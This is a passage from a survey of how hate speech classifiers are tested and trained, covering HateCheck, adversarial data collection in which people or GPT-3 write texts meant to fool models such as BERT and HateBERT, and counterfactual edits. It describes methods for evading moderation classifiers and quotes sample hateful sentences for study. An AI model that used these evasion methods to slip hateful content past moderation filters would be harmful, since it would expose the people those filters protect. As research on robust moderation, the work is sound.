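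Jin and colleagues tested HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, on HateCheck and on a machine-written version of it. Of the 13 hateful tests, HateBERT did worse on the machine-written version of ten and on the original version of only one. The gap reached 30 points for hate phrased as a question. The machine-written messages often express prejudice without slurs or swearing, and HateBERT tended to miss such messages. A developer who relied on HateCheck alone would have overestimated HateBERT's ability to recognise hate.

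For harmless cases, HateCheck was harder than the machine-written suite in seven of 11 tests. On average, HateBERT gave harmless HateCheck cases a hate score of 0.63, compared with 0.36 for the machine-written ones. This may be because a harmless HateCheck case keeps most of the words of a hateful one, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote its harmless messages separately. One of these, "Trans rights are not a threat to society", contains a negation, but its vocabulary is not very hostile. HateCheck is therefore better for testing whether a classifier depends on hostile words, and the machine-written suite is better for testing whether it recognises varied hate.

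### Scores of newer models

Small language models still had trouble with counter-speech in 2025. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three models on HateCheck without giving them any training examples. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had the best macro F1, at 0.85, but misclassified 94% of the statements written to counter hate speech.

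In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), a specialised moderation model called SafePhi reached an F1 of 0.85 on HateCheck, ahead of the other moderation systems compared. If this is the F1 for the hateful class, it is only 0.04 above the score for flagging every case as hateful, which is 0.81.

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) using a short prompt that did not define hate speech. These models did far better than those tested in 2021. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95% and 97%. The 2021 results work out at 56% and 57% for the two BERT models, 69% for Perspective and 48% for SiftNinja. Even MiniMax, the weakest of the four new models overall, correctly classified 84% of the denouncements that quote hate.

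All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases. In 24 of these, they flagged abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", as hateful. HateCheck's definition of hate excludes such abuse, so these shared errors mostly reflect a difference in definition.

Two of the models also missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, although changing only the group in a hateful template should not change the verdict. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 made this mistake, its explanation for women described the statement as personal or as not targeting a group, while its explanation for at least one other group mentioned protected status.

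Wang and Song interpret this as a change in what the model counts as hate speech. Such explanations may not show how a model reached its answer, but the difference in verdicts is real. Some of it may come from ordinary English usage. "That woman" is a common way to refer to someone whose sex is irrelevant, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so replacing one with the other can change more than the name of the group. This doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

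Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which includes sex among the protected characteristics, didn't significantly reduce either gap. It also made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, because the definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. The model applied the definition more literally than HateCheck's labels do.

Classifiers score lower in less widely studied languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides functional tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 cases checked by native speakers. The best model, listed as o3, had F1 scores between 80 and 89 out of 100. Models without extra training did well on threats, slurs and hateful swearing, and worst on counter-speech. Negated hate was also difficult.

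Ng and colleagues then trained the open models on ordinary social media posts, which helped in some languages but not others. Gemma, the strongest open model in most languages, gained almost 6 points in Thai but lost 12 in a related Mandarin test suite. The researchers suggest that the training posts lacked the disguised spellings in the Mandarin tests. Training on more collected posts may not improve results on a functional test if the posts rarely contain what it tests.

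### What a good score leaves open

Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure proves that a model has a weakness, but a pass shows only that the model handled those particular cases. Röttger and colleagues say the same about HateCheck and recommend using it as a supplement to tests on real posts.

The number of cases can make the results look more precise than they are. The 133 negated-hate cases, for example, come from 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. If a classifier mislabels one version of a sentence, it will probably mislabel the other six too. This hardly matters for a result as bad as Perspective's 4%, but a difference of 5 points between two models could come from a single sentence.

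HateCheck's labels are clear enough that we can call an answer wrong with some confidence, but the researchers achieved this by leaving out the cases that people argue about. Moderators have to decide about jokes, replies and remarks that only make sense within a conversation. A classifier that scores 96% on HateCheck may do much worse on these.

High scores from recent models are hard to interpret because the test cases have been public for years and may be in the models' training data. Melis and colleagues suspect this of Llama 3, which did best on HateCheck when the prompt contained no definition. But it also did best without a definition on a dataset of real social media posts, so this pattern is weak evidence that it had seen the test cases. Llama 3 also got 94% of HateCheck's counter-speech cases wrong, which it would not have done if it had memorised the labels. That argument can't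 rule out memorisation by the 2026 models, because they get nearly everything right. Newly written cases would show how much of their improvement carries over to unfamiliar sentences.

Developers can also train on such cases deliberately. Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting or writing extra training examples that resemble the tests a classifier failed, though they warn that these may introduce new biases. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, SafePhi matched the best systems on GPT-HateCheck after training on a tenth of that dataset. It may have become better at recognizing hate speech, but it may also have learned how GPT-3.5 writes. Developers would have to test it on contrasting cases from a different source to separate these effects.

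## What is gained by having people write examples that fool the model?

The researchers who wrote HateCheck had to decide in advance which mistakes to test for. In adversarial data collection, people look for mistakes by trial and error. They enter texts into a working classifier, see its verdicts, and change their wording until it gets one wrong. Researchers then train on these texts. The process is a loop:

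1. Train a classifier on existing data.
2. Ask people to write texts that it will misclassify.
3. Have others check the labels, since a text may only seem to fool the classifier because its author labelled it wrongly.
4. Retrain the classifier with the new texts included.
5. Repeat against the retrained classifier.

Once the classifier can handle the easiest tricks, the writers have to find new ones, so the data should gradually cover more of the problem.

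### Build, break, fix

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) used this loop to detect offensive messages. It started with a BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that the model would label safe but that would be unacceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Each worker could earn up to five points, with two attempts per point. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one.

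In each of three rounds, workers wrote 1,000 messages that fooled the model. Their average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6, so the model became harder to fool.

To test whether ordinary data would have worked as well, the study also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who saw no model. In samples of 100, 13% of these messages contained profanity, compared with none of the first-round adversarial ones. The adversarial messages contained more negation (23% versus 12%) and more figurative language (19% versus 11%). The table shows F1 for the offensive class after training on all three rounds.

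| Tested on | Original model | Ordinary messages added | Adversarial messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary messages | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial messages | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The original model scored zero on the adversarial messages by design, because workers earned points only for messages it had missed. Training on adversarial messages helped most against further attacks, but training on ordinary data gave better results on the other two tests.

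One likely reason is that the workers wrote only offensive messages that the model missed, not harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. The harmless training examples came from friendly small talk. On Wikipedia comments, the model's recall rose from 82% to 86%, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%, which means about two and a half times as many false alarms.

In a further round, workers had to continue a conversation, and their average score went back up to 2.89. One worker told someone who loves reading that reading the menu doesn't count, a reply that isn't offensive out of context. After retraining, a model given the conversation had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for one given only the reply. The workers had found a weakness that more training on single messages would probably not have fixed.

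### Four rounds of hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) looked for both missed hate and false alarms. Their dataset, often called DynaHate, has 41,255 entries. About 54% are hateful, and about 15,000 are perturbations, nearly all of which change the correct label.

They first trained a RoBERTa model on 468,928 entries from 11 public English datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote roughly 10,000 entries in each of four rounds. Other annotators checked the entries, and experts settled disagreements. The instructions changed from round to round:

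- In round 1, annotators used their own ideas.
- In round 2, they received a list of 22 kinds of text that earlier research had found difficult for classifiers. From this round on, half of the entries were minimal edits of the other half, written without seeing the model's verdicts.
- In round 3, they looked for real hateful content online and changed it substantially before entering it.
- In round 4, each annotator concentrated on one target group, read forums where people attack or discuss it, and also looked for difficult harmless texts.

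The table shows how often entries fooled the model in use at the time and how well that model did on held-out entries from round 4.

| Round | Model's training data | Entries that fooled it | Macro F1 on round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public datasets | 54.7% | 0.61 |
| 2 | Round 1 added | 34.3% | 0.61 |
| 3 | Round 2 added | 27.8% | 0.75 |
| 4 | Round 3 added | 27.7% | 0.76 |

The fooling rate is a poor measure of progress because the annotators were changing too. Vidgen and colleagues think it understates the models' improvement, since annotators became more skilled and wrote harder entries. The last column uses the same test for every model, though that test is slightly unfair to the final model, which the round 4 annotators were trying to fool.

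Almost all of the gain on that test came from round 2, and the 11,157 entries from round 1 made no difference. A model trained on round 2 alone, with about 8,000 entries and none of the public datasets, scored 0.75. On round 3 entries it scored 0.77, slightly more than the final model's 0.76, even though the final model had trained on round 3 data.

It is hard to credit the repeated rounds with the improvement, because Round 2 introduced both the list of difficult texts and the minimal edits, and either could have helped without a model in the loop.

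Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last, which did about equally well on hateful and harmless cases. Along the way, accuracy on harmless cases fell to 67% after training on round 1, in which 65% of entries were hateful. The model classified 91% of hateful cases correctly at that point.

### Templates, familiar writers and borrowed hints

During round 2, the researchers noticed that some annotators were entering the same sentence many times with a different group in it. The annotators wanted to cover many groups and to exploit a weakness as often as possible once they had found it. But models easily learn repeated patterns, so these entries made the data less challenging, and the researchers banned such templates from then on. Some entries were also unrealistic because annotators had tried too hard to match the kinds of text on their list.

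The model had also learned patterns in how particular annotators wrote. In round 2, it did well when the same people had written the training and test entries, but its performance dropped substantially when it was tested on entries by annotators whose work had been kept out of training. Geva and colleagues had found the same problem in other language tasks. For the final results, about half of each test set therefore comes from annotators who wrote none of the training entries.

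Greater realism made the labels less certain. Agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reasonable people may therefore disagree about some of the entries that fooled the later models, even after expert review.

Vidgen and colleagues also point out that HateCheck isn't a fully independent test, because the list they gave annotators in round 2 targets similar weaknesses. They found 21 matches between the two datasets after ignoring capitals and punctuation, which is too few to matter much, but the shared categories matter more. HateCheck is largely made of templates, so the repetitive entries that were a flaw in the training data may have helped the model on this test. The improvement from 60% to 95% is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates how much better the model became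 at recognising unfamiliar hate.

### Emoji

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) extended the four rounds, starting with a model trained on all of them but on few examples with emoji. Ten annotators spent three weeks writing texts in which emoji replaced a group's name or a threatening verb, or changed the meaning of a neutral sentence.

At first, more than 60% of the annotators' original emoji entries fooled the model, a higher rate than in any of the four text rounds. After the model was trained on about 2,000 emoji entries, the rate fell by 24 percentage points. Another round of retraining reduced it by only one more point. F1 on held-out emoji entries rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first retraining and then stayed about the same. F1 on the older text entries hardly changed (0.85 before and 0.84 after), so the model could still recognise hate in words.

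Kirk and colleagues also wrote a functional test suite of 3,930 cases. Accuracy on hateful sentences in which an emoji replaced a group's name rose from 33% to 83% after the first retraining. But the retrained model still wrongly flagged more than half of the plain, emoji-free statements such as "My new manager is" followed by the name of a group. A few thousand entries can quickly fix a specific gap, but they may barely reduce an older problem with identity terms.

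The researchers warn that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing unrealistic or easy examples. Recruiting many annotators is also difficult because they need training and support.

### Helping the writers find mistakes

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried to reduce the dependence on annotators' imagination. Their German dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 examples from four rounds, each with a different method:

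- Annotators wrote freely against a German model.
- The researchers machine-translated entries from the English four-round dataset, and annotators checked those that the German model got wrong.
- The model searched a million newspaper sentences for hate speech. Annotators reviewed 3,227 of the 8,056 sentences it flagged, and all but 48 turned out to be harmless.
- Annotators edited difficult examples from the earlier rounds so that the correct label changed.

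Training on the full dataset raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both held-out GAHD examples and the German version of HateCheck, but lowered it slightly on test posts from the original German datasets.

Goldzycher and colleagues also compared the methods by adding 800 training examples from each round separately, then 800 from all four rounds together. These are the percentages of HateCheck cases that the model classified correctly:

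| Examples added | Hateful share of source | Direct threats | Neutral mentions of a group | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.6 | 35.7 | 76.8 |
| Free writing | 46.0% | 85.7 | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| Translations | 73.6% | 99.3 | 4.3 | 78.0 |
| Newspaper sentences | 1.5% | 66.5 | 80.7 | 74.7 |
| Edited examples | 39.4% | 55.7 | 93.6 | 78.1 |
| Mixture | 42.4% | 86.5 | 90.7 | 86.6 |

The translations, most of them hateful, made the model flag almost any mention of a group. The newspaper sentences instead made it miss a third of the threats. The edited examples, although their labels were fairly balanced, made it miss even more.

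Training on a mixture of examples from different rounds worked much better than training on the same number from any single round. Balanced labels can't be the whole explanation, because the free-writing round was also almost balanced and helped much less. Variety seems to matter more than quantity here, since training on all 7,701 GAHD examples brought accuracy to only 89.0%.

### Letting a language model write the examples

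*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 instead of human writers, prompting it with either harmless or toxic sentences about one of 13 minority groups so that it would generate similar ones. This produced 274,186 sentences, about half from each kind of prompt. Only about 2% contain slurs or swear words.

For most of the sentences, no classifier was involved. For 14,174 of them, the researchers used a method called ALICE, in which a classifier helps to choose each word:

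score(word) = ½ log P(word | text so far) + ½ log P(wanted label | text including the word)

The method uses two probabilities. The first comes from GPT-3 and keeps the sentence fluent. The second comes from the classifier, a version of HateBERT, and is the probability of the label opposite to the prompt's. So after a toxic prompt, the method searches for toxic sentences that HateBERT would label harmless, and after a harmless prompt, for harmless sentences that it would label toxic.

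Suppose GPT-3 gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and HateBERT gives the resulting texts probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 of being harmless. The method ranks the words by the product of their two probabilities. The products are 0.02 and 0.06, so the second word ranks higher, although GPT-3 alone would have ranked the first higher.

But the easiest way to make a toxic sentence look harmless is to remove what makes it toxic. In a comparison of 250 sentences, human annotators judged only 40% of the ALICE sentences from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 68% of those GPT-3 wrote without ALICE. The ALICE sentences fooled HateBERT more often (26% versus 17%), but the training labels came from the prompts, so many of the ALICE sentences labelled toxic were probably mislabelled. A human check of the labels, as in step 3 of the loop, would have caught many of these mistakes.

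Training on the generated sentences still helped. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on one collection of social media posts, from 0.60 to 0.67 on another, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the English four-round dataset. But fooling the classifier doesn't seem to have been the reason. When trained on equal numbers of sentences, HateBERT did about as well on the social media posts with or without ALICE, and better without it on the four-round dataset (0.59 instead of 0.54). A RoBERTa classifier, however, did 1 to 3 points better with ALICE.

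*PersonaHate* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses personas to generate synthetic hate speech data for training. The best classifiers trained on this data reached an F1 above 70% on three of four benchmarks with different labelling schemes.

Data written to improve a classifier can also train a model to generate toxic text. Vidgen and colleagues noted this risk when they published their dataset, but thought misuse unlikely. *UniDetox* (2025) later fine-tuned GPT-2 on the dataset to create a deliberately toxic model, then used that model to help produce text that makes other language models less toxic.

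### Does the data fit only one model?

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a dataset built from one model's failures can leave out whatever that model already handles well. For example, if the model recognises slurs reliably, writers will soon stop using them, and the dataset will contain few slurs even if they are common online.

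The main concern about examples written to fool a model is their use in test sets. A new model can get a better score by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test leaves out many cases that the old model got right. In GAHD, about two thirds of the examples are included only because some version of the German model misclassified them. The original version's macro F1 of 0.62 therefore doesn't show that it was worse than OpenAI's moderation service, which scored 0.70, or GPT-4, which scored 0.83 with five examples in its prompt.

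Training data can be skewed in the same way. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested RoBERTa models from the four English rounds, among others, on changing language. They warn that training on examples written to fool a model increases the risk of unrealistic data distributions.

The best evidence for this objection comes from a randomised experiment on question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) gave all workers the same passages and randomly assigned them to write questions that would fool one of two models, or questions with no model involved. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions.

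Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests but hurt elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions. The mix of questions also changed in the way Bowman and Dahl would predict. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 were "when" questions, compared with only 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT, probably because BERT was already good at dates.

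Keeping the questions that failed to fool the model reduced the damage. On SQuAD, a well-known dataset, BERT gave exactly the right answer 43% of the time after training only on questions that had fooled it, 52% after training on a random selection of questions from the same workers, and 56% after training on ordinary questions. This is a point in favour of the English four-round dataset, which also keeps unsuccessful entries and in which only 37% of entries fooled the model.

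GAHD also fits this pattern. The two rounds that kept examples that failed to fool the model helped more consistently than the two that selected almost only the model's mistakes, though the two pairs of rounds also differed in label balance.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds of data collection for the task of judging whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Separate groups of workers wrote statements without a model, while trying to fool a fixed model, or while trying to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set contained about 1,000 statements that experts had written without interacting with a model.

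Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds and then stopped helping much. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It also did significantly better than the one trained on data from the unchanging-model group, so retraining helped. But the experiment used only ten paragraphs, and the test statements were about those same paragraphs. It is unclear how many rounds a subject as broad as hate speech would need.

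For harmful language, the closest comparison is Dinan and colleagues' three-round experiment. It found the same pattern as the question-answering study, but the people writing examples looked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, which could explain much of the drop in performance on ordinary text.

Adversarial data may also be more useful for moderation than for question answering. Vidgen and colleagues argue that people who post hate often look for ways around a classifier, much as their annotators did, so a platform needs to know its own model's weaknesses even if no other model shares them.

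Different models probably share some weaknesses. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the filter used by the streaming site Twitch, on several datasets. AutoMod rarely flagged harmless texts, but most of the false alarms came from the English four-round dataset, whose writers had been trying to fool a different model. Nearly 73% of these wrongly flagged texts contained profanity. The auditors suspect that AutoMod relies too heavily on swear words, but to judge this, one would also need to know how many of the harmless texts it let through contained profanity.

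For classifying the posts a platform actually receives, combining adversarial and ordinary data seems safer than using adversarial data alone. In the question-answering experiment, adding the original training data made models trained on adversarial questions competitive on more of the outside datasets. But the German model, which had also trained on ordinary posts, still did slightly worse on such posts after GAHD was added. Vidgen and colleagues tested their models only on HateCheck and on entries from their own four rounds, so their results don't show whether the models would have classified ordinary posts any better.

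## Does training on minimal label-changing edits improve generalisation?

The second of the four English rounds introduced minimal edits and a list of difficult texts together, so its results don't show how much the edits helped. Other researchers have tested minimal edits on their own. They take a labelled text, ask someone to make the smallest change that makes the opposite label correct, and train a classifier on both versions. They call the combined data counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

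In tests on hate speech and sexism, training on counterfactually augmented data has improved classifiers' performance on other datasets, but has often reduced it somewhat on in-domain data. Most of the gains are modest, and they depend on which words the editors change.

### Edits as experiments

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, introduced the method for film reviews and for inference problems, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To give the word "spurious" a clear meaning, they applied it to associations that come from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from an effect of one thing on the other. An ordinary training algorithm treats "horror" and "terrible" as the same kind of evidence, because both are more common in negative reviews than in positive ones.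 But changing "horror" to "romantic" doesn't turn a negative review into a positive one, while changing "terrible" to "wonderful" might.

A person who understands a review can carry out this experiment on it. The researchers paid crowdworkers to edit reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes. The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and one edited version of each.

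A simple word-counting classifier trained on original reviews was 80% accurate on originals but only 51% accurate, about chance, on edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87% on originals to 82% on edited reviews. After training only on edited reviews, the word-counting classifier was 91% accurate on edited reviews and 58% on originals. Training on both versions worked well for both kinds of review. Words such as "horror" and "romantic", which the editors had left alone, were then no longer among the word-counting classifier's strongest cues.

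Adding edits also doubles the amount of training data, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on 3,400 original reviews. These are BERT's accuracies:

| Training data | Original film reviews | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 88.5% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

CAD cost BERT less than 2 points on film reviews and gained it 4 or 5 on the other sources.

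However, editing leaves traces, and BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. This did little damage here because workers had edited positive reviews to be negative and negative reviews to be positive, so an edited review was equally likely to be either. If editors only turn harmful texts into harmless ones, traces of editing will predict the harmless label.

### What one pair teaches

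A small invented example shows why the choice of edit matters. A logistic regression model has one weight for each word and starts with all of them at zero, so it gives every text a probability of 0.5 of being hateful. In each training step, the weight of every word in a text changes by

correct label − predicted probability

where the label is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless (and the learning rate, which scales the steps, is 1).

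"Immigrants are lazy" is hateful, so the weight of each of its three words rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An editor might make it harmless by changing the target, to "my brothers are lazy", or by changing the opinion, to "immigrants are welcome". The weight of each word in the harmless version falls by 0.5. The table shows the weights after one step on the original and one of the two edits.

| Word | Editor changes the target | Editor changes the opinion |
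|---|---|---|
| immigrants | +0.5 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 |
| lazy | 0 | +0.5 |
| my, brothers | −0.5 each | – |
| welcome | – | −0.5 |

Any word that appears in both versions gains as much weight from one as it loses from the other, which is how CAD removes artifacts. If the original had also mentioned football, "football" would have ended with a weight of zero, and nobody would have needed to know it was a misleading cue.

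But the same cancellation removes useful cues. After the change of target, the model puts no weight on "lazy". It gives "immigrants are lazy" a probability of 0.62, which is right, but it gives the same score to "immigrants are kind" and to any other sentence in which "immigrants" is the only word with a weight. After the change of opinion, the model puts no weight on "immigrants" and gives "my brothers are lazy" 0.62. In each case, training on the other edit as well would help to correct the mistake.

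The cancellation is exact only in the first step. After that step, the model scores the hateful sentence 0.62 and the harmless one 0.27, so the next adjustments are +0.38 and −0.27, and the weight of "lazy" rises by 0.11. The model still learns mainly about the target from the pair, but it also learns to treat "my" and "brothers" as signs of harmless text because the editor happened to choose them as the replacement.

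Hate speech requires both a protected target and an attack. For BERT to learn this from edited examples, the training data needs some edits that change the target and some that change the attack.

### Turning sexist texts into harmless ones

In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues applied the method to sexism. They collected tweets from several sources and statements from psychological questionnaires that measure sexist attitudes, then labelled them all using one definition of sexism. Even before any editing, only 278 of the 678 tweets labelled sexist in the Waseem and Hovy dataset were sexist under the new definition.

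Crowdworkers then edited sexist texts until they were no longer sexist. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". Nobody edited non-sexist texts to make them sexist. To stop models from treating the workers' style as a sign that a text was not sexist, the researchers let edited texts make up only half of the non-sexist training examples. They also kept the training sets with and without edits the same size.

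A logistic regression model trained on unedited tweets had an F1 of about 0.90 on similar tweets. When edited texts replaced all the non-sexist test tweets, its F1 fell below 0.70. Models trained with edits did better on the tests containing edited texts and at least as well on the original tests.

The model's strongest cues also changed. Without edits in the training data, "Kat", the name of a woman on television, was one of the best signs of a non-sexist tweet, because many tweets insulted her without being sexist. With edits, "Kat" dropped out of the top five and "people" became the best sign. "Women" became one of the strongest signs of sexism, which would make sense if many workers had replaced the word.

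On the questionnaire statements, the best BERT model reached a macro F1 of 0.63 when trained with the edits and 0.60 without them. Samory and colleagues describe this as an out-of-domain result, but their mixed training set also drew on questionnaire statements, so the gain is only weak evidence that the edits helped with unfamiliar data.

### Hate speech, sexism and sentiment compared

In a cleaner follow-up test, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained with and without CAD on hate speech, sexism and sentiment. The hate speech pairs came from the four-round English dataset, the sexism pairs from the earlier study, and the sentiment pairs from the film reviews.

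The researchers kept the size of each training set constant by replacing original texts with edited ones. Edited texts made up half of the training data for hate speech and sentiment, and a quarter for sexism, where the edits changed the label in only one direction. None of the test sets contained edited texts. Each construct had one outside dataset: tweets about immigrants and women for hate speech, posts from a public competition for sexism, and general tweets for sentiment. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs.

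| Construct and model | In-domain, without CAD | In-domain, with CAD | Out-of-domain, without CAD | Out-of-domain, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
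| Sentiment, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

In every row, CAD lowered the in-domain score and raised the out-of-domain score. The largest gain on harmful language was 10 points, for sexism with BERT. It came from finding more of the sexist posts. F1 for the sexist class rose from 0.42 to 0.62, while the published scores imply that F1 for the other class stayed at about 0.70.

The gain for hate speech is small. The outside dataset has 1,260 hateful and 1,740 harmless tweets. These counts and BERT's scores imply that it caught about 60% of the hateful tweets without CAD and 65% with it, and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones both times. With CAD, its F1 for the hateful class was 0.62, barely above the 0.59 from flagging every tweet.

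The results also come from only one outside dataset per construct, so they can't show whether the gain for hate speech would hold on posts about religion or disability, or whether the large gain for sexism depends on something particular to the competition's posts.

The in-domain loss also needs some interpretation, because a logistic regression model that only counted words scored 0.92 on the four-round entries, which annotators had written to be difficult. The model's strongest cue for a hateful entry was "love", and its strongest cue for a harmless one was a common swear word. Annotators trying to fool a classifier had probably put friendly words into hateful entries and swearing into harmless ones, which made the data easy for any model that learned the reversed pattern. The repetitive template entries from round 2 may also have made some test entries very similar to training entries.

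Adding CAD removed "love" and the swear word from the top of the list. Part of the fall from 0.98 to 0.93 therefore comes from losing a shortcut that would have been useless or harmful on a platform's ordinary posts.

More edits don't always help. As edits replaced more of the originals in the training data, logistic regression's in-domain scores kept falling, while its out-of-domain scores improved up to a point and then got worse. Sen and colleagues suggest that the models had started to learn cues specific to the edited texts. An equal mixture of originals and edits worked best.

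### Which edits help

To find out which edits were responsible, the researchers used a program to sort them into two kinds. Construct-driven edits change words tied to the construct, such as gender words for sexism or hateful identity terms for hate speech. Construct-agnostic edits make the text harmless by more general means, such as adding a negation or a hedge like "maybe". The program compared the two versions of each text and checked the changed words against word lists. It identified the type of edit correctly in 89 of 100 sampled pairs.

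About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". Only 23% of the hate speech edits involved a word on the identity list, while 55% changed a word with a positive or negative meaning.

The researchers then trained BERT on data in which 10% to 20% of the examples were construct-driven edits, construct-agnostic edits, or an equal mixture of the two. For sexism, construct-driven edits gave the best out-of-domain results, especially at the higher proportion. For hate speech, the mixture did best. Construct-agnostic edits alone gave inconsistent results for both tasks.

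The result for hate speech is what the small example would lead us to expect, since a classifier learns different things from edits to the target than from edits to the attack. But the sorting of edits was rough, because the identity list came from Hatebase and gender words were on a separate list. An edit that replaced "women" in a hateful post could therefore count as construct-agnostic, although it changed the protected target. The mixture's advantage may partly come from better coverage of groups.

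The better result for gender-word edits in sexism is harder to explain this way. A classifier that relied more on gender words would catch more sexist posts in the outside dataset, but it might also flag more harmless posts about women. A later study by some of the same researchers examined these false alarms directly.

### Do the models rely on better cues?

Sen and colleagues also looked at which words the models used, to find out why CAD helped. They did this mainly with logistic regression, because there is no reliable way to rank words by their overall importance to BERT. Their exploratory analysis of BERT showed similar trends for sexism and sentiment, with smaller differences, but they warned against drawing firm conclusions from it.

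For each model, they counted how many of the words that most strongly indicated the construct were core features. With CAD, the share of core features was higher for all three constructs, though the difference was clearer for sentiment and hate speech than for sexism. They conclude that CAD reduces reliance on spurious features.

This evidence is partly circular because the lists of core features were the same word lists that the researchers had used to recognise construct-driven edits. If editors often replace gender words, those words will gain weight for the reason shown in the small example. That gain will count as an improvement in the analysis, even if the model has become too likely to flag any mention of women.

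A second list, which avoids some of this problem, contains words that were frequent in both the training data and the outside dataset and that predicted the outside dataset's labels. With this list, CAD made much less difference for sexism and sentiment. For hate speech, the model without CAD had the higher share of core features once the ranking was long enough. The second list is also flawed, since it includes words such as "south" and "elvis", but it provides little evidence that CAD makes models rely on cues that work elsewhere.

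The model's strongest cues for harmless text included "people", "adults", "kids" and "grownups" for sexism, and "food", "cars", "cats", "dogs" and "foxes" for hate speech. Editors had evidently removed hate by aiming the insult at something else, and the model learned their usual substitutes. These words are new artifacts, like "my" and "brothers" in the invented pair.

### Synonym swaps

Because CAD trains a classifier to change its answer when a small edit changes the meaning, it might make the classifier too sensitive to small edits that preserve the meaning. To check this, Sen and colleagues automatically replaced words in the in-domain test texts with synonyms and, in a separate test, replaced named entities with others. They report that performance fell no more for models trained with CAD than for models trained without it.

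That is true of the entity swaps, which hardly affected any model. It isn't true of the synonym swaps for hate speech. These are BERT's macro F1 scores before and after the swaps:

| Construct | Without CAD | Drop | With CAD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.04 |

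The drop was four times as large with CAD for hate speech, but slightly smaller for sexism and sentiment. With logistic regression, CAD increased the drop for all three constructs by 1 to 4 points.

The hate speech result may be the reverse of the trade-off that Chen and colleagues found, where training a model to ignore synonym swaps made it less responsive to changes of meaning. Alternatively, the model without CAD could rely on patterns in the four-round entries that survive a synonym swap. An automatic synonym for a group's name may also change whom a sentence attacks, so a model could be right to change its answer. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that a hate speech classifier trained on CAD will withstand rewording.

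### Features the editors left alone

Joshi and He (2021) make the strongest theoretical objection to CAD in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They argue that CAD teaches a model only the core features that editors happened to change, and may stop it from learning the others.

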